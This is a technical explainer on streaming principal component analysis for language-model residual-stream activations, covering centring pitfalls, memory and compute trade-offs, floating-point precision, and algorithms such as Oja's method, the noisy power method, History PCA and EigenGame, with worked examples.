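# Streaming PCA for Language Model Activations: Guarantees, Memory Savings and Failures on Residual-Stream Data

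## What are the dominant activation directions of a language model?

The dominant activation directions of a language model are the directions along which its activations vary most. Activations are the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that the model produces for every piece of text at every stage of processing. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It describes each vector with a few new coordinates that keep as much of the variation as possible. Streaming PCA estimates the same directions from a single pass over the data, without storing the data or the large matrix that ordinary PCA relies on. This makes it well suited to language models, because even a modest collection of text yields a great many numbers.

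### From text to vectors

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of d numbers. These vectors then pass through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. If a token's vector is h when it enters a layer, the attention module computes an update a, the MLP computes an update m from h + a, and the vector that leaves the layer is h + a + m.

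The vector after any layer is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and every update so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) made this picture standard. Here, an activation means the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 activations at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, each activation has d = 4,096 entries.

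Inspecting the 4,096 coordinates one at a time can miss properties that the model represents. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that no operation in the residual stream singles out the coordinate axes. A property such as whether a text is in French may therefore lie along any direction, spread over thousands of coordinates.

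### Covariance, and what happens without the mean

Take n activations x₁, …, xₙ from one layer and let μ be their mean. Two matrices, each with d rows and d columns, summarise how the activations spread:

- the covariance matrix, C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ
- the second-moment matrix, M = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

The covariance matrix C differs from the second-moment matrix M only in subtracting the mean μ first. Multiplying out the brackets gives M = C + μμᵀ, where the extra term μμᵀ acts only along the direction of the mean.

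For any unit vector u, the variance of the activations along u is uᵀCu. An eigenvector of C is a direction v that C only scales, so that Cv = λv, and its eigenvalue λ equals the variance along v. A covariance matrix has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another, called the principal directions. They are sorted by eigenvalue, starting with the largest, λ₁. The first is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

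For example, when d = 2, the points (5, −1), (1, −5), (4, −4) and (2, −2) have mean (3, −3).

| Point | Minus the mean | First coordinate squared | Product of the two | Second coordinate squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −1) | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, −5) | (−2, −2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, −4) | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (2, −2) | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The covariance matrix has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (4, 4), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) again, so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The points vary most along the rising diagonal, (1, 1), because it has the larger eigenvalue.

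If we don't subtract the mean, the same sums give a second-moment matrix with rows (11.5, −7.5) and (−7.5, 11.5). Its eigenvectors happen to be the same two diagonals, but their order is reversed. The rising diagonal still has eigenvalue 4, while the falling diagonal now has 19, of which 18 comes from the mean. The top direction has turned by 90 degrees and now points from the origin to the mean of the points, so it doesn't show how they vary.

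This matters for language models because their activations share a large common component. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) subtracts the mean before computing every measure it reports, because a few shared directions would otherwise dominate comparisons between activations. But subtracting the mean can also remove useful signal. *HeadEdit* (2026), a method for adjusting a model's behaviour, applies PCA to differences between the internal vectors for undesirable and desirable outputs. The mean of those differences is the contrast that all the pairs share, and in one test on a Llama model, centring removed part of a signal that was useful for control. The remedy was to add the mean direction back explicitly.

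The term "covariance" can be misleading in the streaming literature. *Streaming PCA* (Jain, Jin and colleagues, 2016), one of the main theoretical papers, uses it for the average of aaᵀ over data points a, without subtracting the mean. This matrix equals the mean-subtracted covariance when the data has mean zero, but the two differ for raw activations. A method that follows such a paper exactly will therefore estimate the eigenvectors of M.

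### How much variance, and how large an error

Captured variance is the share of total variance that lies inside a chosen subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space through the origin). For the top k principal directions, it is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all d eigenvalues. In the example, the rising diagonal captures 4/5, or 80%. Someone who forgot to subtract the mean and chose the falling diagonal would capture 20%.

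A few directions can capture much of the variance in a real model's activations. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) collected activations from six models, with d in the thousands, on simple tasks such as naming a country's capital, and rescaled each activation to length one. Thirty principal directions captured between 40% and 90% of the variance. The rescaling removed all variation in length, so raw activations can give a very different result.

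The error in a single estimated direction is usually measured by the sin-squared error. If w is the estimate and v the true direction, both unit vectors, this is 1 − (wᵀv)², the squared sine of the angle between them. It ranges from 0, when they lie on the same line, to 1, when they are perpendicular, and it ignores sign because v and −v describe the same line. The uncentred estimate above has an error of 1. Most errors fall between these extremes. For example, if the same cloud of points had its mean at (4, 0), the top eigenvector of the second-moment matrix would lie about 5 degrees from the horizontal axis and 40 degrees from the correct diagonal, giving a sin-squared error of 0.41.

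Two subspaces of dimension k have k principal angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between a line in one subspace and a line in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between two such lines that are perpendicular to the lines already chosen in their own subspaces. If the columns of a matrix V̂ are the k estimated directions and the columns of V are the k true ones, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of V̂ᵀV (the factors by which that matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular axes). The sin-squared error of the estimated subspace is the sum of the squared sines of these angles, or sometimes only the largest squared sine.

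### Why close eigenvalues make directions unstable

No estimate of the covariance matrix is exact, and how much a small error changes the subspace spanned by the top k eigenvectors depends on the eigengap, the difference λₖ − λₖ₊₁ between the last eigenvalue kept and the first discarded. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) interprets the Davis–Kahan theorem by treating the error in the matrix as noise and the eigengap as the strength of the signal. The error in the subspace grows as the ratio of noise to signal increases.

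Suppose the true covariance matrix is diagonal, with eigenvalues 4.1, 4 and 1, and the estimated matrix differs only by a spurious covariance of 0.1 between the first two axes. The estimated top direction is then 32 degrees from the true one, a sin-squared error of 0.28. The plane spanned by the top two directions is unchanged, because the error only rotates them within it. If the spurious covariance of 0.1 is instead between the second and third axes, whose eigenvalues are 3 apart, the plane tilts by just under 2 degrees.

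Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, turn this into a bound. For a single direction, the sine of the angle is at most twice the size of the matrix error divided by the distance to the nearest neighbouring eigenvalue. For the top direction here, the bound is 2 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 2, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1. For the plane of the top two directions, only the gap between the second and third eigenvalues matters, which is 4 − 1 = 3, and the bound is 0.094. The actual sine in the tilted case is 0.033.

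When two eigenvalues are exactly equal, the individual directions are not meaningful, because the variance is the same along every line in their shared plane and any pair at right angles serves equally well. Two runs of PCA on different samples of text may therefore return quite different second and third directions and still agree on the subspace. The captured variance barely changes: in the example, the direction that is 32 degrees off captures 44.8% of the variance, against 45.1% for the true one. Such an error matters for interpreting the second direction by itself, but not for summarizing the activations compactly.

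### What researchers use principal directions for

Researchers were applying PCA to neural network activations before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues trace the practice to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 used it to follow the internal states of a small network through a sentence word by word. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA to study the characters that chat models can play. They instructed three open models to act as each of 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and collected up to 1,200 answers per character. They averaged the middle-layer activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character, subtracted the mean of these vectors from each, and ran PCA on the results.

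Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, captured 70% of the variance among characters. The top direction ran from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and reviewers, and it ordered the characters in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' ordinary assistant persona was close to one end. These are principal directions of averages, not of individual activations, and they captured only 19% to 34% of the activation variance on ordinary chat responses. For further work, Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference between the assistant's mean activation and the characters' mean activation instead, because the top principal direction may not have the same meaning in another model.

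Other researchers compute principal directions to remove them. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal proceedings, used directions that represent emotions. It applied PCA to activations from 250 emotionally neutral stories, took the top directions that together captured half the variance, and subtracted from each emotion direction its projection onto their span. On held-out stories, the correct emotion then ranked 3.9 out of 23 on average, compared with 12 by chance. Because this comparison is with chance rather than with the directions before subtraction, it is better evidence that the final directions work than that the subtraction helped.

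### Three ways to fail

Both uses rely on the computed directions being the true principal directions, and on those directions being useful. With a streaming method, three separate things can go wrong.

Jain and colleagues prove their guarantee for data points that are independent of one another and stay within a fixed bound. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so the guarantee does not apply to them, although the algorithm may still find the right directions.

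A streaming PCA algorithm can fail to converge, so that its estimate never settles on the top eigenvectors however much data it receives. Oja's algorithm, which moves its current directions towards each new data point, can fail this way if the steps are too large. The sin-squared error is the right measure for detecting this failure, because it compares the algorithm's estimate with the principal directions computed exactly on a sample small enough to allow it.

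That comparison doesn't help when the algorithm accurately estimates a direction that isn't useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a single direction holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models examined. This is an effect of massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates of a few tokens. An algorithm that returns this direction is working correctly, but a researcher can learn very little from the result about the content of the text. Barez and colleagues report a milder form of the problem. In recent benchmarks, PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour, partly because variance is a poor guide to what matters in a particular context.

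The signal of interest can also lie among the directions that PCA discards. In the experiments of *Fresh in memory* (2025), a model trained on two datasets in turn retained a trace of their order in its activations, which a linear classifier could detect. The top principal direction captured under 7% of the variance and the first ten under 30%. The two datasets overlapped completely when plotted on the top two directions, and a more accurate estimate of those directions would not have separated them.

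## When is the covariance matrix too big to build?

The covariance matrix of d-dimensional activations has d² entries, while a streaming method that estimates k principal directions stores roughly dk numbers, so the matrix is larger by a factor of about d/k. For a single layer of almost any published language model, the matrix fits easily in memory, and building it takes little computation compared with running the model. It becomes too big when a researcher concatenates the activations of many layers into one vector.

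### Memory

A 32-bit number takes four bytes. The table compares the exact matrix with k = 64 streaming directions for several shapes of model.

| What is analysed | Length of each vector | Exact covariance | 64 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 67 MB | 1 MB |
| One layer of Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 1.07 GB | 4.2 MB |
| All 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, one matrix per layer | 8,192 | 21 GB | 168 MB |
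| The same 80 layers joined into one vector | 655,360 | 1.7 TB | 168 MB |

The covariance matrix is symmetric, so storing only one triangle of it would halve the exact figures.

Width has grown much more slowly than the number of parameters. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with about 100 billion parameters and 48 layers, but its width is 4,096, the same as Llama 3.1 8B's. The extra parameters are in the MLPs. Each layer has 129 of them, called experts, and each token uses only a few. The default settings for Mistral 4 in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.configuration* also give a width of 4,096, with 36 layers. Some models are wider. Mistral's Large model of November 2024 has 88 layers of width 12,288, so its covariance matrices would take up 604 MB per layer and 53 GB in total.

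A covariance matrix of the joined layers shows whether a direction in layer 10 tends to vary together with a direction in layer 40, which separate matrices for each layer can't show. The joined matrix contains a block for every pair of layers, so with 80 layers it has 6,400 blocks instead of 80 and takes 80 times the memory. The streaming estimate takes 168 MB either way. Researchers have used a streaming method called EigenGame to analyse vectors of about 20 million dimensions, whose covariance matrix would take 1.6 petabytes.

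### Computing cost

To build the matrix, a program adds xxᵀ to a running total for each activation x, which takes d² multiplications and d² additions. At width 8,192 that is 134 million operations per token at each layer, or 10.7 billion per token across 80 layers. The forward pass, which computes activations and predictions from a text, takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 140 billion for a 70-billion-parameter model. Building the exact matrix at every layer therefore adds less than 8% to the computation in the forward pass.

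The proportion is similar for mixture-of-experts models. Solar Open uses about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 20 billion operations. Updating 48 covariance matrices of width 4,096 takes another 1.6 billion.

Finding the eigenvectors at the end takes roughly 10d³ operations. At width 8,192, this is about as much computation as running the 70-billion-parameter model on 40 tokens, and it is needed only once per layer.

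Streaming PCA can take as much computation as updating the exact covariance matrix. Oja's algorithm needs about 4dk operations to move its k directions towards a new activation, far fewer than the 2d² needed to update the matrix, but it must then make the directions orthonormal again. *Streaming PCA: averaging from a geometric perspective* (Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar, 2026) gives the computation for this step as on the order of dk² operations. With d = 4,096 and k = 64, k² equals d, so orthonormalising after every token takes about as much computation as updating the exact matrix. Processing tokens in blocks and orthonormalising once per block avoids most of this work.

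For the 80 joined layers, however, the exact update takes 859 billion operations per token, about six times as many as the forward pass.

### When to build it

Exact accumulation is the sensible default for one layer at a time at every width in the table. It gives the sample's principal directions for every k at once, has no step size to tune, and, unlike Oja's algorithm, cannot fail to converge. It is also the sensible default for all layers at once, with a separate matrix for each, if 21 GB of memory is available. With less memory, a researcher can process the layers in groups and rerun the model for each group.

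Streaming saves more memory when more matrices are needed at the same time. Comparing 20 kinds of text across all 80 layers would take 430 GB for the exact matrices, or 3.4 GB for 64 streaming directions per matrix. If the layers are joined into one vector, a single GPU or an ordinary server can't accumulate the exact covariance matrix over a long stream.

When the number of activations, n, is much smaller than d, another exact method is to build the n × n matrix of their inner products. This matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the d × d second-moment matrix, up to scale, and the principal directions are easy to compute from its eigenvectors. Subtracting the mean from the activations first gives the covariance version. For 10,000 tokens and the 80 joined layers, the n × n matrix takes only 400 MB, but the activations themselves take 26 GB. Both figures grow with the number of tokens,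 so the method doesn't extend to a stream of millions of tokens.

### Adding up the matrix batch by batch

Researchers who compress language models often need the dominant directions of a large set of internal vectors. They commonly replace a weight matrix W, which turns a layer's inputs X into outputs XW, with the product of two thinner matrices. The replacement that changes the outputs least keeps the outputs' dominant directions. These outputs come from individual weight matrices instead of the residual stream, but their widths are similar and the arithmetic is the same.

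Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) build the matrix exactly in *Swift-SVD*. Their program starts with an n × n matrix of zeros, where n is the width of the output. For each token, it computes the output y and adds the outer product of y with itself to the matrix. After the last token, it performs a single eigendecomposition. They call the summed matrix a covariance matrix, but they do not subtract the mean, so it is a second-moment matrix up to scale.

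The covariance matrix takes the same amount of memory regardless of how much text is used. The usual sample is 256 passages, which for ordinary text are 2,048 tokens each, or about 524,000 tokens in total. At width 4,096, storing the outputs in 32-bit numbers would take 8.6 GB, while the matrix takes 67 MB.

Swift-SVD was also fast. Compressing a model to three different sizes took 621 seconds in total with 16 passages and 827 seconds with 512. Dobi-SVD, a rival method that uses incremental PCA, took 63,641 seconds with 512 passages, or almost 18 hours. Qi and colleagues attribute this to Dobi-SVD running a full singular value decomposition (SVD) for every passage, which computes a matrix's singular values and their corresponding perpendicular axes. Avoiding one large matrix can therefore be much slower than building it. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Swift-SVD finished on one 80 GB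 GPU, while Dobi-SVD and another rival, SVD-LLM, ran out of memory.

To get a covariance matrix from the same procedure, a program also keeps the sum of the activations, which takes only d more numbers, and subtracts μμᵀ at the end. Rounding can make the result wrong when the mean is large. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 1,000 and a variance of 0.01. Its mean square is 1,000,000.01, but 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the variance is lost to rounding before the subtraction. It is safer to subtract an approximate mean, such as the mean of the first thousand activations, from each activation before multiplying, and to correct for the small difference from the true mean at the end.

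### Why forming the matrix loses precision

Let X now be the matrix with one row per activation. The eigenvalues of XᵀX are the squares of the singular values of X, so forming XᵀX squares the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. If the singular values of X span a factor of 10,000, the eigenvalues of XᵀX span a factor of 100 million. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits, too few to represent both ends of that range together.

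Computing XᵀX in 32-bit arithmetic can lose a direction that X records accurately, as a small example adapted from *COALA* (Parkina and Rakhuba, 2025) shows. Let X have rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.0002). Its singular values are about 1.41 and 0.00014, both of which 32-bit arithmetic can handle. But XᵀX has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.00000004), and the last entry rounds to 1 in 32 bits. The rounded matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so the second direction is lost.

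Lower precision makes this worse. Language models usually compute their activations in 16-bit numbers, commonly fp16 or bf16. The largest number fp16 can represent is 65,504, so squaring an entry of 256 overflows. bf16 has a much larger range but only two to three significant digits. If a program adds 1 repeatedly to a bf16 total, the total stops growing at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. In 32-bit floating point, the same total stops growing at about 16.8 million, which a long stream of tokens can reach.

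Parkina and Rakhuba avoid forming XᵀX by using a QR factorisation, X = QR, where Q has orthonormal columns and R is a d × d upper-triangular matrix. Because QᵀQ is the identity, XᵀX = RᵀR, so R has the same singular values and principal directions as X (without centring). An SVD of R then gives those directions.

When X is too long to hold in memory, a tall-skinny QR factorisation computes R in pieces:

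1. Factorise the first block of activations and keep only its R.
2. Place this R on top of the next block and factorise the combined matrix.
3. Keep the new R, discard everything else, and repeat until the data run out.

Several GPUs can also factorise different blocks at once and merge the results in pairs. Working in blocks matters because X can be large: for Llama 3 8B, 100 passages of 2,048 tokens give an X of 11.7 GB at the model's widest point, where the vectors have 14,336 entries. The QR method avoids the loss of precision and doesn't require storing X, but R is itself d × d, so memory still grows with d² and the method doesn't help when the covariance matrix is too big.

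### Does the lost precision matter in practice?

Parkina and Rakhuba compared three ways of compressing one weight matrix in a small Llama 3 model, using a 64-bit calculation as the reference. The two methods that formed XᵀX had large errors whatever the rank of the approximation. The effect on the finished model was less clear. They compared the plain QR version with SVD-LLM, which forms XᵀX, on seven question-answering tests, with most of the computation in fp16. The QR version won three, lost two and tied two, and most differences were within the margins of error. A version with an added regularisation term did better, but that term changes the problem being solved, so its advantage is not evidence about rounding.

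Qi and colleagues report that their method is numerically stable even though it builds the covariance matrix. They tested this on random matrices, where the method's error matched the theoretical minimum. This is an easy test, because the largest singular values of a random matrix are not far above the typical ones. In the key and value modules of a Llama model, they found singular values as high as 100,000, with medians far lower. Building the covariance matrix squares these values, so 100,000 becomes 10 billion, and 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 1,024 apart. Rounding errors can therefore hide directions with singular values below about 30.

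Fontanari, Rulli and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *LRCC*, a study of compressed models that vary the amount of computation they spend on each token. As baselines, they ran COALA, Swift-SVD and SVD-LLM with the same rank for each weight matrix. The three methods would give equivalent results in exact arithmetic. With Llama 2 7B compressed to 90% of its size, COALA reached a perplexity of 7.27 and the other two 7.33 (lower is better). With the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, COALA reached 19.77 and the other two 21.05. Numerical error could plausibly explain these differences, and if so, it mattered much more in the smaller model.

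Fontanari and colleagues used the QR route, which is more accurate in theory, for the Llama models. On Qwen3-4B, however, COALA's decomposition did not converge, so they accumulated the matrix as in Swift-SVD instead. They do not explain the failure. The problem was probably in the SVD that follows the QR factorisation, because the SVD is iterative while the factorisation takes a fixed number of steps.

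Compression is also more sensitive to these errors than PCA. Some compression methods invert XᵀX or a factor of it, which turns its smallest and least accurate eigenvalues into the largest. Finding the dominant directions doesn't require an inverse. Rounding in 32 bits changes the matrix by roughly a ten-millionth of its largest eigenvalue, or perhaps ten times that after many additions. With the larger error and an eigengap of 1% of the largest eigenvalue, the bound of Yu, Wang and Samworth limits the sine of the angle between the computed and true subspaces to about 0.0002.

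Massive activations can remove this margin. Delisle and Tan found up to 99.9% of the variance in a single direction. If the remaining 0.1% were spread evenly over the other 4,095 directions of a model of width 4,096, each would have an eigenvalue about four million times smaller than the first. The gaps between those eigenvalues would be smaller still, and 32-bit rounding could make every direction after the first inaccurate. Real eigenvalues are less evenly spread, so the leading few directions would probably still be accurate. Using 64-bit numbers throughout reduces the rounding error by a factor of about 500 million. It also doubles the memory, to 134 MB at this width, and is much slower on many GPUs.

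### Measured memory

The memory figures so far for streaming methods count only the stored directions, but a working program needs more memory than that. Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar measured the peak memory of three Python programs for elliptical component analysis, a form of PCA designed for data with extreme values. One was their own streaming method, based on Oja's algorithm, and the other two store a full matrix. Each program received 400 observations one at a time and estimated a single direction.

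| | 100 dimensions | 4,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming method | 0.03 MB | 0.34 MB |
| First matrix method | 1.2 MB | 282 MB |
| Second matrix method | 1.4 MB | 295 MB |

To estimate one direction at 4,000 dimensions, close to the width of Llama 3.1 8B, the streaming method used 827 times less memory than one rival and 864 times less than the other. It was also faster, taking 0.12 seconds against 40.1 and 7.9. A vector of 4,000 64-bit numbers takes 0.032 MB, and the streaming program held the equivalent of about ten. Its memory advantage would shrink for 64 directions. At 1,000 dimensions, going from one direction to three doubled its memory, while the matrix methods' memory stayed the same. By a simple count of stored numbers, the advantage at 4,000 dimensions falls from 4,000-fold for one direction to about 60-fold for 64. A laptop can easily hold the 282 MB a matrix method used,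 so the saving is seldom necessary at this width.

The same researchers also analysed 1.3 million mouse brain cells, with activity measured for 27,998 genes in each. They ran one of the matrix methods without storing the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying a few directions by it and rereading the data each time. This reduced the memory from 18 GB to under 400 MB, but took 1,014 seconds, compared with 192 for a single pass of the streaming method. On held-out cells, the five streaming directions scored 0.0786 on a measure similar to captured variance, and the directions from many passes scored 0.0788.

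Going back through the data is harder with a language model. Saving the activations of 80 layers of width 8,192 as 16-bit numbers takes 1.3 MB per token, or 1.3 TB for a million tokens. Without saved activations, the model has to run again for every pass, at 140 billion operations per token.

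## How do streaming methods find principal directions without that matrix?

Streaming methods can do without the covariance matrix because they only need to multiply vectors by it. For an activation x and a direction w, (xxᵀ)w = x(xᵀw). Evaluating the left side requires building a d × d matrix, but the right side only requires computing the number xᵀw and scaling x by it, which takes no storage beyond the vectors themselves.

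Averaging x(xᵀw) over all the centred activations gives Cw exactly. That is enough to run the power method, which multiplies w by C, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each multiplication scales the component of w along each principal direction by that direction's eigenvalue, so the component along the direction with the largest eigenvalue eventually dominates. The four example points used earlier have eigenvalues 4 and 1, and w = (1, 0) has equal components along the two diagonals. After one multiplication, the ratio of the components is 4 to 1 and the sin-squared error is 0.059. After three, the ratio is 64 to 1 and the error is 0.0002.

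Every multiplication in the power method takes a full pass over the data. Streaming methods need only one pass in total because they use new activations for each multiplication. They differ mainly in how much weight they give the newest activations relative to the current estimate.

### Oja's algorithm

The variance along a unit vector w is wᵀCw. Its gradient, the direction in which it increases fastest, is 2Cw, so gradient ascent would repeatedly add a small multiple of Cw to w. Cardot and Degras (2015), in *Online Principal Component Analysis in High Dimension*, derive Oja's algorithm by replacing the unknown C with xxᵀ for a single new activation. One activation is a very noisy substitute for C, but xxᵀ equals C on average, so the steps are right on average. For one direction, the algorithm is:

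1. Draw a random unit vector w.
2. For the next centred activation x, compute the projection xᵀw.
3. Replace w with w + ηx(xᵀw), where η is the step size.
4. Divide w by its length and return to step 2.

Each update moves w towards x if the projection is positive and towards −x if it is negative. The size of the move grows with the square of the activation's length, so making an activation ten times as long moves w a hundred times as far before the rescaling.

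The table shows three updates on the centred example points, starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1. The correct direction is the rising diagonal, (0.71, 0.71).

| New point x | xᵀw | w + 0.1x(xᵀw) | Rescaled w | Sin-squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | (1.40, 0.40) | (0.96, 0.27) | 0.24 |
| (1, −1) | 0.69 | (1.03, 0.21) | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.31 |
| (−2, −2) | −2.35 | (1.45, 0.67) | (0.91, 0.42) | 0.12 |

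The point on the falling diagonal makes the estimate worse, but by less than the others improve it. Before rescaling, each long point multiplies the component of w along the rising diagonal by 1.8, and each short point multiplies the component along the falling diagonal by 1.2. Two passes over all four points reduce the error to 0.04.

Each of these points lies exactly along a principal direction, but most activations don't. Each activation therefore also pushes w slightly away from the right direction, and with a constant step size w keeps fluctuating around it. The usual remedy is to shrink the steps over time, for example in proportion to 1/n after n activations. The right rate depends on the eigengap, which is rarely known in advance.

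The random start also matters. *The Fast Convergence of Incremental PCA* (Balsubramani, Dasgupta and Freund, 2015) gives an example in which starting from the first data point fails. Suppose every point lies on a coordinate axis. One in a hundred is at distance 1 along the first axis, and the rest are at distance 0.1 along one of 99 others. The first axis has by far the largest variance, but 99% of the time the first data point is on another axis. If w starts there, every later point is either parallel or perpendicular to it, so w never changes direction. A random unit vector has a component along every axis, so it does not get stuck this way.

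The algorithm stores its estimates of k directions as the columns of a d × k matrix V̂. It replaces V̂ with V̂ + ηx(xᵀV̂), computes the factorisation V̂ = QR, and keeps Q as the new V̂. Without this factorisation, every column would converge towards the top principal direction. QR preserves the direction of the first column and removes from each later column its components along the columns before it. The first column therefore evolves as it would if k were 1, and the later columns converge to the later principal directions in order.

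Cardot and Degras note that delaying the QR step does not change the subspace that the columns span. Running it once every k activations takes on the order of dk operations per activation on average, the same as the update. Delaying it much longer is risky because the columns become nearly parallel, and rounding errors can then erase the differences between them.

### The noisy power method

Mitliagkas, Caramanis and Jain (2013), in *Memory Limited, Streaming PCA*, reduce the noise of single activations by averaging a whole block before each update. Hardt and Price (2015), in *The Noisy Power Method*, analyse the same procedure for general data and allow it to carry p columns, where p can be larger than k:

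1. Draw a random d × p matrix and orthonormalise its columns to get V̂.
2. Set a second d × p matrix, S, to zero.
3. For each of the next B centred activations, add x(xᵀV̂)/B to S, leaving V̂ unchanged.
4. Factorise S = QR, replace V̂ with Q, and return to step 2.

At the end of a block, S equals the block's covariance matrix times V̂, although the program has stored only two d × p matrices. The "noise" in the method's name is the difference between this product and the true covariance matrix times V̂.

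There is no step size, but the block size involves a similar trade-off. If a stream has a million activations and the (k+1)-th eigenvalue is 90% of the k-th, each update shrinks the unwanted component by a factor of about 0.9 relative to the wanted one. A hundred blocks of 10,000 shrink it to 0.003% of its starting size, while ten blocks of 100,000 shrink it to 35%. Smaller blocks allow more updates, but each block's covariance matrix approximates the true one less accurately. With B = 1 and one column, S is a multiple of x, so the estimate is just the latest activation.

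The method is so sensitive because it discards the old V̂ after each block. Oja's algorithm would add a small multiple of S to V̂, but the noisy power method replaces V̂ with S, which has the same effect as an infinitely large step. In the running example, a block containing only (1, −1) and (−1, 1) would turn an estimate of (0.91, 0.42) to the falling diagonal, giving an error of 1.

With exactly k random starting columns, some combination of the k wanted directions is likely to be almost perpendicular to every column, and noise can then erase the small overlap before it grows. A few extra columns make this much less likely. The output is a p-dimensional subspace that should contain the top k directions. To extract them in order, a program can project one more block onto V̂, compute the p × p covariance matrix of the projections, and rotate V̂ by that matrix's eigenvectors. With p = 80,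 the matrix has only 6,400 entries.

### History PCA

Yang, Hsieh and Wang (2018), in *History PCA*, object that the noisy power method needs very large blocks, and that with a fixed block size its error levels off at a value of order 1/B. Their method keeps a compressed record of earlier blocks: the k current directions V̂ and a diagonal matrix Λ of their estimated eigenvalues. When block number τ arrives, with covariance matrix C_τ, the method looks for the top eigenvectors of

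((τ − 1)/τ) V̂ΛV̂ᵀ + (1/τ) C_τ.

The weights give every block equal influence. To find the eigenvectors, the method repeatedly multiplies V̂ by this matrix and orthonormalises the result. It evaluates each product from right to left, so it never forms a d × d matrix.

Suppose the first block is (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and the second is (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first block's covariance matrix has eigenvalue 8 in the direction (1, 1), and the second's has eigenvalue 2 in the direction (1, −1). Averaging the stored record of the first block with the second block's covariance matrix gives eigenvalues 4 and 1, which are correct for all four points. Yang and colleagues also add an identity matrix to the first block's covariance matrix, mainly for their convergence proof. This raises the stored eigenvalue from 8 to 9 and the averaged one from 4 to 4.5, but leaves the directions unchanged. In general,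 the record is only approximate because it omits everything outside the top k directions.

Repeated multiplication requires keeping the block in memory, but blocks can be as small as ten activations. With one multiplication per block, the method needs only order dk memory and becomes a version of Oja's algorithm. The step size for each direction is then 1/((τ − 1)λ), where λ is its estimated eigenvalue, so it doesn't need to be tuned. The simpler published version for a single direction loses this advantage because it leaves out the eigenvalues and assumes that the largest is 1. If the largest is 100, the newest block outweighs all the earlier ones combined until about the hundredth block. The general version with k = 1 avoids this.

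### EigenGame

The QR step becomes awkward when V̂ is too large for one device, because it needs all the columns together. Gemp, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *EigenGame*, replace it with penalties. They treat each direction as a player in a game, whose payoff is the variance it captures minus a penalty for overlapping with the directions ranked above it. With M = XᵀX for a matrix X of activations, the payoff of direction i is

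uᵢ = v̂ᵢᵀMv̂ᵢ − Σⱼ (v̂ᵢᵀMv̂ⱼ)² / (v̂ⱼᵀMv̂ⱼ), summed over j < i.

The first direction has no penalty and maximises variance. The second does best by capturing the most variance uncorrelated with the first, and so on down the ranking. If the top k eigenvalues are positive and distinct, the top k eigenvectors are the game's only Nash equilibrium, apart from their signs. At this equilibrium, changing any one direction while the others stay fixed cannot increase its utility.

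Each device moves its direction along the gradient of its payoff, rescales the direction to length one, and sends it to the devices handling lower-ranked directions. The update still multiplies by X and Xᵀ in turn, so no device builds M.

Gemp and colleagues demonstrated the method on ResNet-200, an image classifier. For each of about 1.2 million images from the ImageNet collection, they joined the outputs of all the network's residual blocks into one vector of about 20 million numbers. Storing these vectors would take 195 TB. They assigned one direction to each of 32 TPUs, Google's AI chips, and each chip ran its own copy of the network on batches of 128 images. Finding the top 32 directions took about nine hours.

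They had no exact answer for comparison, so they checked the result indirectly. They concluded that the directions were eigenvectors because the penalties averaged only 2.5% of the captured variances. However, small penalties show only that the directions are nearly uncorrelated with one another, not that they capture the most variance, because any subspace has an orthonormal basis for which all the penalties are zero.

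They made a better check on ResNet-50, a smaller network whose activations take 24 TB. They ran Oja's algorithm slowly for one direction at a time, removing each finished direction from the data before starting the next, and plotted the results beside EigenGame's. EigenGame found 25 directions in two hours, but it took three passes through the data rather than one.

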